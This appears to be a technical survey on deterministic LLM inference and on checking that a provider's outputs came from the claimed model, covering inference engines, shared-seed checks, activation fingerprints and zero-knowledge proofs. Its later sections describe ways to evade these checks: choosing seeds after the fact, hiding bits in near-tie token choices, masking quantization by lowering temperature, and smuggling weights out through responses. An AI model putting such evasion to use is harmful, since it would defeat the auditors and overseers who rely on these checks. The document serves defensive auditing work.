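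Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) point out in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* that such a model is deterministic only for the batch as a whole. A response can therefore depend on the content of the other requests in the batch, as well as their number. Batch-invariant arithmetic cannot fix this, because the other requests can change which calculation a token goes through. To recompute one customer's response, an auditor might need every other customer's tokens from the same batch, which a provider may be unable to share for privacy reasons.

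A model has this problem only if the server enforces such limits. The Feynman experiment used a mixture-of-experts model, and changing the kernels made all 1,000 completions identical. That would be unlikely if the requests had been competing for places.

The other effect can occur even without a limit on the experts. If the router gives two experts almost equal scores, a rounding difference can send a token to a different expert, which may change the result by much more than the original error. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is one reason LLM-42 discarded 45 per cent of its fast tokens on the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with 24 per cent on Qwen3-32B, a model of similar size without experts. Batch-invariant kernels and fixed batch shapes do prevent this second effect, because they remove the rounding difference before it reaches the router.

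## Testing inference engines that claim to be deterministic

An auditor who recomputes an agent's response rarely does it the way the provider's server did. The server may have cut the prompt into chunks, reused part of the KV cache from an earlier request, and then generated the response one token at a time. The auditor usually starts with an empty cache and processes the whole transcript as prefill. Batch invariance covers only differences in which other requests the server was processing at the same time.

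*Vosti* (Qin, Du et al., 2026) tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang for all these differences. The modes mostly passed with one model and failed every kind of test with another. The paper also introduces its own inference engine (the program that runs a model for its users), called Vosti, and a computer-checked proof that the engine is deterministic.

### A definition of deterministic inference

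Let W be the configuration, which includes the model's weights, the number formats, the GPU, and any software or settings that affect the results. At output position i, the engine computes logits ℓ_i and emits a token y_i. Take two runs, A and B, with the same W, the same prompt and the same initial sampler state. The engine is deterministic if

ℓ_i(A) = ℓ_i(B) and y_i(A) = y_i(B)

for every position i that both runs reach, where the logits must be equal in every bit. If A stops after 40 tokens and B after 65, the first 40 positions have to match. The other requests, the chunks and the contents of the cache may all differ. Comparing logits is stricter than comparing tokens, because two runs with slightly different logits usually still choose the same token.

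The definition does not require correct answers. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that always returned zeros as logits and the same token would satisfy it. The definition also does not require progress, so an engine that never answered would pass.

### Testing vLLM and SGLang

Qin and colleagues ran four kinds of test on an NVIDIA H200, comparing the complete logits each time:

- **Batch composition:** they ran 32 prompts alone and in batches of two, four and eight.
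- **Chunked prefill:** they cut 18 prompts into chunks of 64 to 1,024 tokens and compared the results with those for the uncut prompts.
- **Prefill against decode:** they generated a response to each of three prompts, then recomputed 128 positions of each response by prefill in a separate engine.
- **Cache reuse:** they processed prompts from an empty cache, and again after another request had filled all or part of the cache.

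They tried each repeatable mode with two attention kernels, FlashAttention 3 and one written in Triton, a programming language for GPUs. The tables give the number of matching pairs, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

| Llama3.1-8B | Batch (296) | Chunks (90) | Prefill and decode (384) | Cache reuse (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, ordinary | 177 | 49 | 53 | 3 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, either kernel | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
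| SGLang, ordinary | 156 | 50 | 59 | 4 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 296 | 90 | 3 | 13 |
| Vosti | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

| Gemma3-4B | Batch (296) | Chunks (90) | Prefill and decode (384) | Cache reuse (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, ordinary | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
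| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, ordinary | 81 | 42 | 5 | 2 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
| Vosti | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

Qin and colleagues do not call the mismatches bugs, because an engine's developers may never have promised, for example, that prefill and decode would match. The batch results for Gemma3-4B are harder to excuse, because vLLM's mode is named for its independence from the batch.

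Some of these mismatches arise because Gemma3-4B has layers that attend only to a limited window of recent tokens. FlashAttention 3 enforces this window only if the longest text in the batch requires it, and it divides up the sums differently when it does. One user's long conversation can therefore change the rounding in another user's short one. A test on one model is weak evidence about another, even on the same engine and GPU.

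### Why prefill has to match decode

With Llama3.1-8B, SGLang's Triton kernel passed every batch and chunk test, but only 3 of the 384 prefill-decode pairs matched. Those three may just be the first tokens after each of the test's three prompts, which come from prefill in both runs and so don't compare prefill with decode.

This is the most important of the four tests for an auditor, because the auditor uses prefill to check what the server produced by decode. With this kernel, an honest provider's logits would differ from the auditor's at about 99 per cent of positions, so an exact comparison would reject honest records as well as forged ones.

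The mismatch also carries over into an agent's later turns. By the twentieth tool call, the server's cache holds keys and values that decode produced for the agent's earlier messages, while the auditor's cache holds ones produced by prefill. The server and the auditor both process the new tool result by prefill, but they start from slightly different caches.

An auditor could feed the recorded tokens through decode one at a time, as Cankaya did to compare decode runs on identical text. This follows the original calculation more closely but is slower than prefill. The auditor could also accept small differences, as some seed-based checks do. Cankaya found that switching between prefill and decode usually changed the numbers less than switching to another type of GPU or attention method, so an honest provider's logits should still be close to the auditor's.

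SGLang's Triton kernels use different algorithms for prefill and decode, so reading the KV cache in fixed-size pieces does not make their results match. In vLLM's Triton kernel, the results can differ because reading a piece that is entirely masked for a token can still change a stored intermediate value, which affects later rounding. Suppose the kernel processes 64 tokens at a time and reads the cache in pieces of 32. During decode, it reads only the first piece for token 20. During prefill, it processes token 20 together with token 64, so it also reads the second piece, all of which is masked for token 20.

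### How the Vosti proof works

The proof has two parts. One covers the engine, which schedules requests and manages the cache, and the other covers the GPU kernels.

The engine proof rests on a rule about cached values. For every position p in a stored stretch of text,

cached value at p = f(W, t_1, …, t_p)

where t_1 to t_p are the tokens up to that position, and f gives the keys and values the model would compute for p from an empty cache. Reusing the cache then gives the same result as recomputing it.

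Vosti stores the cache in pages, each covering a block of tokens. Suppose two customers' conversations begin with the same refund policy. Vosti uses a hash to find pages that might fit the second conversation, then checks that the actual tokens and the pages before them match, so it never reuses a page because of a hash collision. This also prevents the fault that Shah and Kathrotia reported, in which a server kept cached values from text that the harness had deleted, because only the pages before the deleted text still match after a deletion.

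The proof is by induction. The rule holds at the start because the cache is empty. If it holds before a step, the engine computes the same logits as it would from an empty cache, and the new values it stores also satisfy the rule. The tokens then match for the same reason as in two replicas.

This argument requires batch-invariant kernels. To prove that Vosti's kernels qualify, a second program checks that a kernel performs the same operations in the same order on the same numbers whether the request runs in a batch or alone. The program does not have to calculate rounding, because the same operations on the same numbers round the same way. For attention, it also proves that reading a piece the token must ignore changes nothing.

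Vosti picks its kernels and their settings when it starts and never changes them in response to traffic. If it has no verified setting for a request, it rejects the request.

### What the proof leaves to trust

The engine proof is 64,952 lines long, more than four times the length of the code it covers. Qin and colleagues still have to trust the compiler that turns the kernels into GPU instructions, the GPU itself, the program that checks the kernels, and the link between the two parts of the proof. They also assume that attention never receives infinite or undefined numbers, which Vosti does not check while it runs. Vosti matched on all 5,488 test comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models, which provides some evidence for these assumptions.

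Vosti runs on a single GPU and does not yet support mixture-of-experts models, so it cannot serve many of the largest models. The proof also cannot show that a provider who claims to run Vosti is really running it.

Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes. In simulated agent sessions, where decode took over 90 per cent of the time, it finished 1.14 to 2.20 times faster than those modes. It was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and the ordinary modes of both engines. Its prefill was slower than either engine's, which is a drawback for auditors because prefill is the phase they would use most.

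### When the auditor has a different GPU

The configuration W includes the GPU, so Vosti's guarantee does not apply if the auditor uses another type of GPU. The auditor does not need the same physical card, since Cankaya got identical results on NVIDIA A100 cards from two cloud companies. Software versions also matter. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU software, changed a model's activations by 1 to 5 per cent, although moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the A100.

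GPUs do most matrix multiplication on special units called tensor cores, and the chip's design fixes how these units round and add. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares nine multiplications run on the tensor cores of three types of NVIDIA GPU. The A100 and the L40S gave identical results on all nine, but the H100's results differed from theirs every time because its generation uses a different instruction.

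Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, write this limit into their guarantee. Let d be a deployment, which includes the GPU type, the software and the batch size. Let L_t(x, d, π) be the logits for a protected prompt x at step t, where π describes the other requests in the batch. BlockLock promises that

L_t(x, d, π_1) = L_t(x, d, π_2)

in every bit, for any two sets of other requests that fit the batch. The same d appears on both sides, so the promise does not extend from an A100 to an H100.

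BlockLock fixes the shape of the batch, like CoRun, but lets prompts share prefill. In its main mode, each prompt gets a row of fixed width, so a prompt of 180 tokens might receive 12 tokens of padding to fill a row of 192. The guarantee has three conditions:

- The protected request always has the same shape and position.
- The kernels repeat their results exactly when the shape is the same.
- The KV cache passes unchanged from prefill to decode.

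Qi and colleagues ran each protected prompt ten times alongside different prompts in the batch, across 1,336 combinations of prompt, model, hardware and batch size. BlockLock reproduced the protected output every time, while ordinary batching did so in about 53 per cent of comparisons. In vLLM, BlockLock took 5.4 to 6.9 per cent longer than ordinary batching but less than half as long as vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

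The second condition can fail even when a prompt runs alone. On an H100, the default attention kernel gave three different responses in three runs of one prompt at temperature zero. In one case, a logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which swapped the top two tokens. Disabling that kernel and a reduced-precision number format made the responses identical. Cankaya had found such variation only in kernels with atomic adds, but the researchers did not establish what varied inside this one. An auditor should therefore repeat a run on each new set-up before treating a mismatch as evidence of tampering.

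BlockLock's guarantee applies only when both runs being compared decode, and it doesn't cover chunked prefill or reuse of the cache between requests. An auditor who relied on it would have to regenerate the whole response on the same type of GPU, with the same batch size and row width.

### Making different GPUs agree

Cooper and colleagues tried to remove the dependence on the GPU. Their system, ReproFuse, replaces the kernels for a model's linear layers, the large matrix multiplications that account for most of its arithmetic. It follows four rules:

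- It avoids tensor cores and uses the GPU's general-purpose cores, which round according to a published standard.
- It uses the same kernel settings on every GPU. Engineers often let software choose the fastest settings for each machine, but in a test with nine matrix shapes, the three GPUs chose the same settings for only three.
- It splits a long sum into a number of pieces that depends only on the sum's length, and adds the pieces in a fixed order.
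- It uses the same order of addition for every batch size up to 64.

The A100, L40S and H100 GPUs gave identical bits on seven test multiplications. The next tests ran three models on four sets of questions at temperature zero. With ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, between 31 and 100 per cent of the responses in each test differed between at least two of the GPUs. LayerCast, an earlier method that computes in 32-bit precision but does not fix the order of addition, reduced this to at most 0.51 per cent. ReproFuse had no differences in 11 of the 12 tests, and one token out of 381,426 changed in the other.

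That token changed because ReproFuse still uses the standard attention kernel, which gives slightly different results on the H100. The gap between the top two logits was identical on the A100 and the L40S at 98.4 per cent of positions, but at only 9.6 per cent when either was compared with the H100. An auditor who checked an A100's work on an H100 would therefore find that almost all the tokens matched but most of the logits differed slightly.

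Cooper and colleagues also measured how often models come close to a tie. The share of positions where the gap between the top two logits is smaller than some small number x is roughly ρx, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17. As an illustration, suppose ρ is 0.1 and changing the GPU always shifts the gap by the same amount δ. About half of these shifts widen the gap, so the chance that a token changes is ρδ/2. The table uses the median shifts from the experiment, with the shifts for LayerCast and ReproFuse measured against the H100:

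| | Shift δ | Chance per token | Chance in 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arithmetic | 0.063 | 0.3% | 96% |
| LayerCast | 0.000036 | 0.0002% | 0.2% |
| ReproFuse | 0.0000079 | 0.00004% | 0.04% |

Shrinking the differences tenfold makes changed tokens ten times rarer, but only exact equality rules them out.

ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast. But because it gives up tensor cores, its kernels still took about 2.4 times as long as a tensor-core version for typical decode work and 5.6 times as long for prefill.

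The experiment also showed that an auditor could easily overlook a change in the prompt. The standard prompt template for one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, inserts the current date. When runs fell on different days, this alone made up to 37.6 per cent of the responses differ between GPUs. A provider should therefore log the final text the model received, or at least the date in it.

Some projects make results match on an even wider range of hardware. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small language model whose entire training run anyone can repeat bit for bit on CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs, although its main calculations ran several times slower than the standard ones. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) uses whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. Its logits matched exactly on ARM and x86-64 processors. The auditor can benefit from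 either approach only if the provider adopts the new arithmetic.

### Imitating the provider's GPU

An auditor who knows which GPU the provider used can also simulate it in software, without owning one or changing the provider's kernels. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) fed carefully chosen numbers to NVIDIA's tensor cores to work out how the cores round and in what order they add. Using those rules, they exactly reproduced multiplications of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an ordinary processor.

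Cankaya's emulator also covers the rest of the model. It exactly reproduced one of the two main types of block in Qwen3-4B for four types of NVIDIA GPU. For an attention block processing 4,000 tokens, it matched all 71 million numbers he compared. The emulator does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models or some proprietary kernels that H100-generation GPUs use on short texts.

Emulation is slow, so Cankaya proposes checking a random sample. If a provider misreports a share p of its records and the auditor checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

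1 − (1 − p)^k

When p is 0.1 per cent and k is 3,200, this is 96 per cent. For a large model and records of 6,000 tokens, he estimates that the arithmetic alone would occupy three server processors for a day, and that emulation would need at least ten times as many processors.

Cankaya also uses rounding errors as evidence of what hardware and software a provider ran. Batch invariance removes some of this evidence. If a provider using ordinary kernels adds unreported requests to a batch, the larger batch often changes the logits of the reported requests, and an auditor who recomputes them with the reported batch size will find a mismatch. With batch-invariant kernels, the logits stay the same, so the auditor cannot detect the extra requests from them.

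## Checking a model's outputs with a shared random seed

An exact check needs the same type of GPU, kernels and batch sizes as the provider's, or a slow emulator. An auditor without these can instead tolerate small numerical differences and look for ones too large to come from rounding. *DiFR* (short for "divergence from reference"; Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes two such checks. Token-DiFR compares the tokens a provider returned with the ones a trusted copy of the model would have chosen using the same random numbers, and Activation-DiFR compares activations.

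The provider runs the model and the verifier runs the trusted copy. Both can be the same company, since a provider can use the checks to find its own mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug kept the model from choosing its most likely tokens, and some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

### Sampling with shared noise

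Most modern inference engines, including vLLM, sample with a method called Gumbel-Max. The engine draws a random number g_i for every token i in the vocabulary, multiplies it by the temperature T, adds it to the token's logit ℓ_i, and picks the token with the highest total:

z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i

The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution. A program can produce one by drawing u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computing g = −ln(−ln u), so u = 0.5 gives 0.37 and u = 0.99 gives 4.6. With this noise, each token is chosen with the same probability as in the method that lays the tokens' intervals end to end. The seed determines all the noise, so if the provider and the verifier use the same seed and temperature, their totals can differ only because their logits differ.

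### The gap between two tokens

The verifier computes the totals from its own logits and the shared noise. Let v be the token with the highest total and c the token the provider claims to have sampled. The Token-DiFR score is

gap = z_v − z_c

The gap is zero if the two tokens are the same, and it grows as the verifier's copy favours its own token more clearly. Suppose the refund agent chooses between three tokens at temperature 1:

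| | Verifier's logit | Shared noise | Verifier's total | Provider's logit | Provider's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up | 2.500 | 0.110 | 2.610 | 2.490 | 2.600 |
| Escalate | 1.350 | 1.245 | 2.595 | 1.360 | 2.605 |
| Refund | 0.500 | −0.890 | −0.390 | 0.500 | −0.390 |

Rounding has moved two of the provider's logits by 0.01, which is enough to swap the top two tokens. The provider honestly returns "escalate", and the verifier computes a gap of 2.610 − 2.595 = 0.015. If someone at the provider replaces the token with "refund", the gap is 2.610 − (−0.390) = 3.000, far more than rounding differences of this size could cause.

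Without the seed, the verifier would know only that an honest provider would pick "refund" 9 per cent of the time, so its appearance would be weak evidence of tampering.

Many servers discard unlikely tokens before they sample. If the verifier's copy discards the claimed token, the gap is infinite, so Karvonen and colleagues cap it to keep one token from dominating an average. At temperature zero, the noise disappears and the verifier needs no seed. For engines that sample with intervals, Karvonen and colleagues propose scoring how close the shared random draw comes to the claimed token's interval instead.

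### Why the verifier forces the recorded tokens

Token-DiFR is a form of forced recomputation, so one flipped token does not affect the rest of the comparison.

Letting the model generate freely again with the same seed would rarely reproduce the whole response. If rounding flipped 2 per cent of tokens independently, the chance that all 300 tokens of a response matched would be 0.98^300, or about 0.2 per cent. Forcing the re-run to follow the original tokens would give about 294 gaps of zero and six small ones for the same response.

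### Who chooses the seed

The check fails if the provider can choose the seed after seeing the result. In the example, a provider that wants a refund could try seeds until the model picks "refund", which would take about eleven attempts on average. If it then reported that seed, the verifier would compute a gap of zero. The client or the auditor should therefore set the seed, or both sides should fix it in advance. Karvonen and colleagues ask providers to accept a seed with each request, which vLLM already does.

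A provider also has some freedom at near-ties, where either token passes. Cankaya objects to approximate checks because a dishonest provider could use this freedom to hide messages in ordinary text. The shared seed greatly reduces how much the provider can hide but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose 2 per cent of positions have two acceptable tokens. A 300-token response then has six such positions and can carry six hidden bits. Without a shared seed, the provider could choose among all the responses the model might plausibly give, and could hide roughly 160 bits at the average unpredictability Karvonen and colleagues measured for Qwen3-8B.

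### Tests on three models

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model answered 2,000 prompts in up to 512 tokens. The reference set-up was vLLM on an H200 GPU with 16-bit numbers and temperature 1. Four other set-ups were honest but noisier, because they used A100 GPUs, split the model over four GPUs, or ran it in HuggingFace's software instead of vLLM.

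Another four set-ups each had one fault: model weights stored in 4 bits, a KV cache stored in an 8-bit format (FP8), a temperature raised to 1.1, or the wrong seed. Storing numbers in fewer bits is called quantization, and a provider might do it secretly to save money.

The table gives the share of tokens that matched the verifier's choice for two of the models:

| Provider's set-up | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
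|---|---|---|
| Same as the verifier's | 99% | 99.9% |
| A100 GPU | 99% | 97% |
| HuggingFace's software | 99% | 95% |
| 8-bit KV cache | 97% | 96% |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 85% |

The paper gives a general match rate of over 98 per cent of tokens, but two of the honest set-ups for Qwen3-30B-A3B fall below it. The last row shows why a high match rate is not enough. At most positions, one token is almost certain to be chosen whatever the noise, so even a provider with the wrong seed agrees with the verifier most of the time. Because these positions provide hardly any evidence, the verifier has to average the gaps over many tokens.

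To turn the averages into a decision, the researchers compared batches of tokens from honest and faulty set-ups. They measured the separation by AUC, the chance that a faulty batch scores higher than an honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They also computed a stricter version that counts only thresholds at which the verifier wrongly flags at most 1 per cent of honest batches. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the stricter scores were:

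| Tokens per batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit KV cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

In the paper's main result, Token-DiFR detects 4-bit weights with an ordinary AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. A verifier who can accept only a few false alarms needs up to 1,000 tokens. The researchers drew the tokens in each batch at random from many responses, so 300 consecutive tokens from one response might carry less evidence.

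For the two smaller models, Token-DiFR detected large faults after 100 to 500 tokens and the 8-bit cache after 1,000 to 5,000. The mixture of honest set-ups made almost no difference. Samples this large test a provider's service as a whole, but a single 40-token response that ends in a refund is too short for the averages to show much about it.

### A noisier model on different hardware

Averaged gaps never detected the temperature fault in Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest set-ups included different GPUs. When the provider and verifier both used the reference set-up, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

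The sizes of the gaps explain the difference. On matching hardware, only about one honest token in 1,000 had a gap above 0.01 (leaving aside tokens that the verifier's copy discards). When an honest provider used a single A100, one in 1,000 had a gap above 4.02. With the 8-bit cache, that threshold was lower, at 1.80. The gap of 3 in the refund example would therefore be strong evidence against a provider with matching hardware, but an auditor who checks an A100's work on an H200 should expect a few such gaps in a long honest transcript.

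HuggingFace's software differed even more, and Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the honest group in their main results for this model. They argue that a verifier must decide how much variation to accept, and they considered noise on the scale of an 8-bit cache too much. When they included HuggingFace, the 8-bit cache also became hard to detect. They could not tell whether the mixture of experts or the serving software caused the noise.

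How a verifier combines the gaps also affects which bugs it can detect. In another test, a simulated bug made the sampler ignore the logits for 1 per cent of tokens and pick at random between the top two. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaging the gaps failed to detect the bug, but a score that counted only the very largest gaps detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

### Comparison with cross-entropy

A verifier without the seed can measure how surprising the tokens are on average. This measure, cross-entropy, is the mean of −ln p, where p is the probability that the verifier's copy of the model gives each claimed token. The refund token in the example would score −ln 0.093 = 2.4.

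Cross-entropy needs roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect some faults, including quantization. A dishonest provider can also hide quantization from it by lowering the temperature, which offsets the slight rise in average cross-entropy that quantization causes. For Qwen3-8B, 4-bit weights raised the average from 0.38 to 0.40, and lowering the temperature to 0.89 brought it down to 0.37. Detectors based on cross-entropy then did little better than guessing. Under the same attack, the average Token-DiFR gap rose from 0.05 to 0.06, because changing the temperature made the provider disagree with the verifier more often.

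In Qwen3-30B-A3B, cross-entropy did better at detecting the faults that average gaps missed. A higher temperature shifts the model towards less likely tokens throughout the output, even though it seldom changes which token is chosen for a given draw of noise. A verifier can compute both scores from the same logits.

### Fingerprints of activations

A faulty model's activations differ slightly at every position, even where it picks the right token, so a verifier who compares activations can detect the fault from far fewer tokens. But the provider has to record something about the activations, and storing them all would take too much space. For Llama-3.1-8B, the final activations alone take 8,192 bytes per token.

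TOPLOC (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), which predates DiFR, keeps the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large values less than small ones. To save space, it stores a polynomial that passes through the values instead of listing them with their positions. Suppose the two largest activations are 5 at position 3 and 13 at position 7. The line y = 2x − 1 passes through both points, so the provider sends only the coefficients 2 and −1. The verifier finds the largest activations in its own run, evaluates the line at their positions and compares the results with its own values. With 128 points and whole-number arithmetic, the record takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens.

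The verifier then counts how many of the 128 values differ in order of magnitude. In tests with different GPUs and attention kernels, honest runs had at most 28 mismatches, against a limit of 38. When the provider secretly added an instruction to the prompt, there were at least 67. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests or in tests with substituted models, but Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic.

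Activation-DiFR instead compresses the activations with a random matrix P, which both parties generate from a shared seed. P has only a few rows, each as long as the activation vector a. The provider sends the short vector Pa, and the verifier computes Pâ from its own activations â and measures the distance between the two. Random projections roughly preserve the distances between vectors, apart from a constant scale factor (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma).

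In a small example with four activations and two projections, the first projection adds all four activations and halves the sum. The second does the same after changing the signs of the second and fourth activations.

| | Activations | Fingerprint | Distance from the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 3, 1, −2, 4 | 3.0, −2.0 | |
| Honest provider | 3.02, 1, −2, 3.98 | 3.0, −1.98 | 0.02 |
| Quantized model | 2.6, 1.2, −2.3, 4.1 | 2.8, −2.5 | 0.54 |

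In the tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an ordinary AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, and perfectly by the stricter measure from four. The 8-bit cache took about 16. Karvonen and colleagues then measured how many bytes per token each method needed to detect the 8-bit cache with a score of at least 0.999:

| | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, matching H200s | 0.31 | 0.63 |
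| Qwen3-30B-A3B, matching H200s | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, A100 provider and H200 verifier | 7.25 | 32 |

### Text the model did not choose

Matching activations show that the model processed a text, but not that it generated the text. Suppose an employee writes "refund 800" into a response. The provider can run this text through the real model, record the activations and send their fingerprints. The verifier runs the same text through its own copy, gets the same activations and detects no problem. TOPLOC has the same weakness.

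Token-DiFR can detect forged model responses that recorded playback accepts, because the model would probably have chosen different words with the agreed seed. This works only if the forged passage is long or unlikely enough to stand out from the noise.

Karvonen and colleagues argue that fingerprints still deter a provider from using a cheaper model, since it must run the correct model anyway to produce them. But Ong and colleagues describe how the provider can still save money by writing the response with a small model and running the large model only once over the finished text, as prefill.

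*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used TOPLOC when training a language model on text generated by untrusted computers. The project penalised computers whose results failed a check. Its validators checked the sampling separately from the activations.

### What a check costs

Each of these checks takes one prefill pass over the transcript. According to Karvonen and colleagues, prefill often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation does. *INTELLECT-2* reports that TOPLOC checks can take as little as a hundredth of the time the provider spent generating.

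The saving applies only to tokens the model generated, which may be a small part of an agent's transcript. Suppose the refund agent's transcript contains 19,000 tokens of instructions and tool results and 1,000 tokens from the model, and that generating a token takes as much GPU time as prefilling four. If the provider reuses its KV cache, the original run takes as much GPU time as prefilling 19,000 + 4 × 1,000 = 23,000 tokens. The verifier prefills 20,000, so its check takes 87 per cent as much GPU time as the original run. If the harness summarised or rewrote the history during the run, the verifier also needs a separate pass for each version of the context.

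Token-DiFR adds no work for a provider that already uses a known sampling method and seed. The activation checks add a little work, which for TOPLOC takes about 0.26 milliseconds per token on Llama-2-13B.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A verifier who is not allowed to see the weights cannot run a trusted copy of the model. With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider can show that a specific model produced an output without revealing the weights. The provider first publishes a short cryptographic commitment to the weights, then attaches to each response a proof that the committed model produced it.

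For a long time, checking a model's outputs was far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a figure of 803 seconds for a system called zkLLM to prove one pass through Llama-2-13B. A TOPLOC check on the same model took 81 milliseconds, about a ten-thousandth of the time.

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that can prove that replies came from a version of Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100, and checking a proof takes 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that proving takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time that vLLM needs to process the same text as a prompt. A Token-DiFR check processes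 the text this way once, so a proof takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as a check.

FlashProve also covers a slightly different model from the one a provider normally serves, using whole-number arithmetic and at most 1,024 tokens of context. Ticong reports that none of 192 stored replies from the ordinary floating-point model matched the whole-number model's top choice at every token. An honest provider would have to serve the whole-number version or accept a looser check.

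*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system that also proves the sampling step, using a seed the provider did not choose. Proving 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost about 6 cents. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and repeated proofs would eventually leak the weights, so the system suits openly available models. Sable's whole-number version of the model picked the same top token as the original at only 86.3 per cent of positions, so their replies would soon differ.

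| | GPU work for one check | Verifier needs the weights | Covers random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | One prefill, by the verifier | Yes | Yes |
| Activation-DiFR and TOPLOC | One prefill, by the verifier | Yes | No |
| FlashProve | 70 to 95 times a prefill, by the provider | No | No |
| Sable | 41 to 50 times a run of its own model, by the provider | No | Yes |

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid the substitute model by proving randomly chosen parts of the floating-point calculation, within a tolerance for rounding. But at the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every response and still pass. These settings are meant to catch providers that swap in a cheaper model for a whole response, so a single forged refund could go undetected.

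### Speculative decoding

Many providers speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. A correct implementation gives every response the same probability as ordinary sampling, but it uses the random numbers differently, so the same seed can produce different tokens. An honest provider could therefore fail the standard Token-DiFR check.

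Karvonen and colleagues outlined a solution but did not test it. The provider would record whether each token was an accepted proposal, a replacement for a rejected one, or an extra token added after the main model accepted every proposal. The verifier would then run both models over the text and score each token under the matching rule. Speculative decoding has many variants, and each might need its own rule.

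### Public services and closed models

Token-DiFR is most clearly useful for models whose weights anyone can download. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts at temperature zero to five companies that serve Llama-3.1-8B. Groq's results were close to the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's resembled the 8-bit version it advertises. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. At least Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template, which changes the text the model receives, so greater divergence does not show that a company's model was worse.

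Temperature-zero tests like this find honest mistakes, but a dishonest provider could recognise the tests and run the correct model only for those requests. To check ordinary traffic, the verifier needs the seed, the exact sampling method and the full context. Song points out that customers of closed models lack the weights and the seed, and often can't see the system prompt or the model's reasoning. For a closed model, the verifier would have to be the provider or an auditor with access to all of these.

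Customers can still run statistical tests on the text alone, although these are less sensitive. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that a simple text classifier perfectly separated a 4-bit version of Llama-3 70B from the 16-bit version, but scored 0.53 on the 8B model, close to guessing. Such tests also need samples from the genuine model. *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that if the weights are secret, a customer can only compare the service's current outputs with its past ones, which may reveal that something changed but not which model is running.

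## What partial replay can guarantee against a compromised server

The company behind a closed model has everything a shared-seed check needs, so it can use one on its own servers in case an intruder has taken one over. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies an intruder who wants to steal the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

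Model weights are very large files, so Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes protecting them by capping the total data that can leave the inference servers. At 10 GB a day, copying out a 1 TB model would take 100 days. But the servers have to send customers their responses, and a tight cap would cut off a popular service. An intruder can also hide data for an outside accomplice in those responses by choosing among tokens that would all read naturally.

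### The security game

Rinberg and colleagues define security as a game between an attacker and a warden, the program that checks responses. The attacker's program on the server receives a random string of n bits, which stands for the weights, and writes a response. The warden replays the response with the known seed and either flags it or lets it through. If the warden lets it through, an accomplice tries to reconstruct the string from it, and the attacker wins only if the accomplice gets every bit right.

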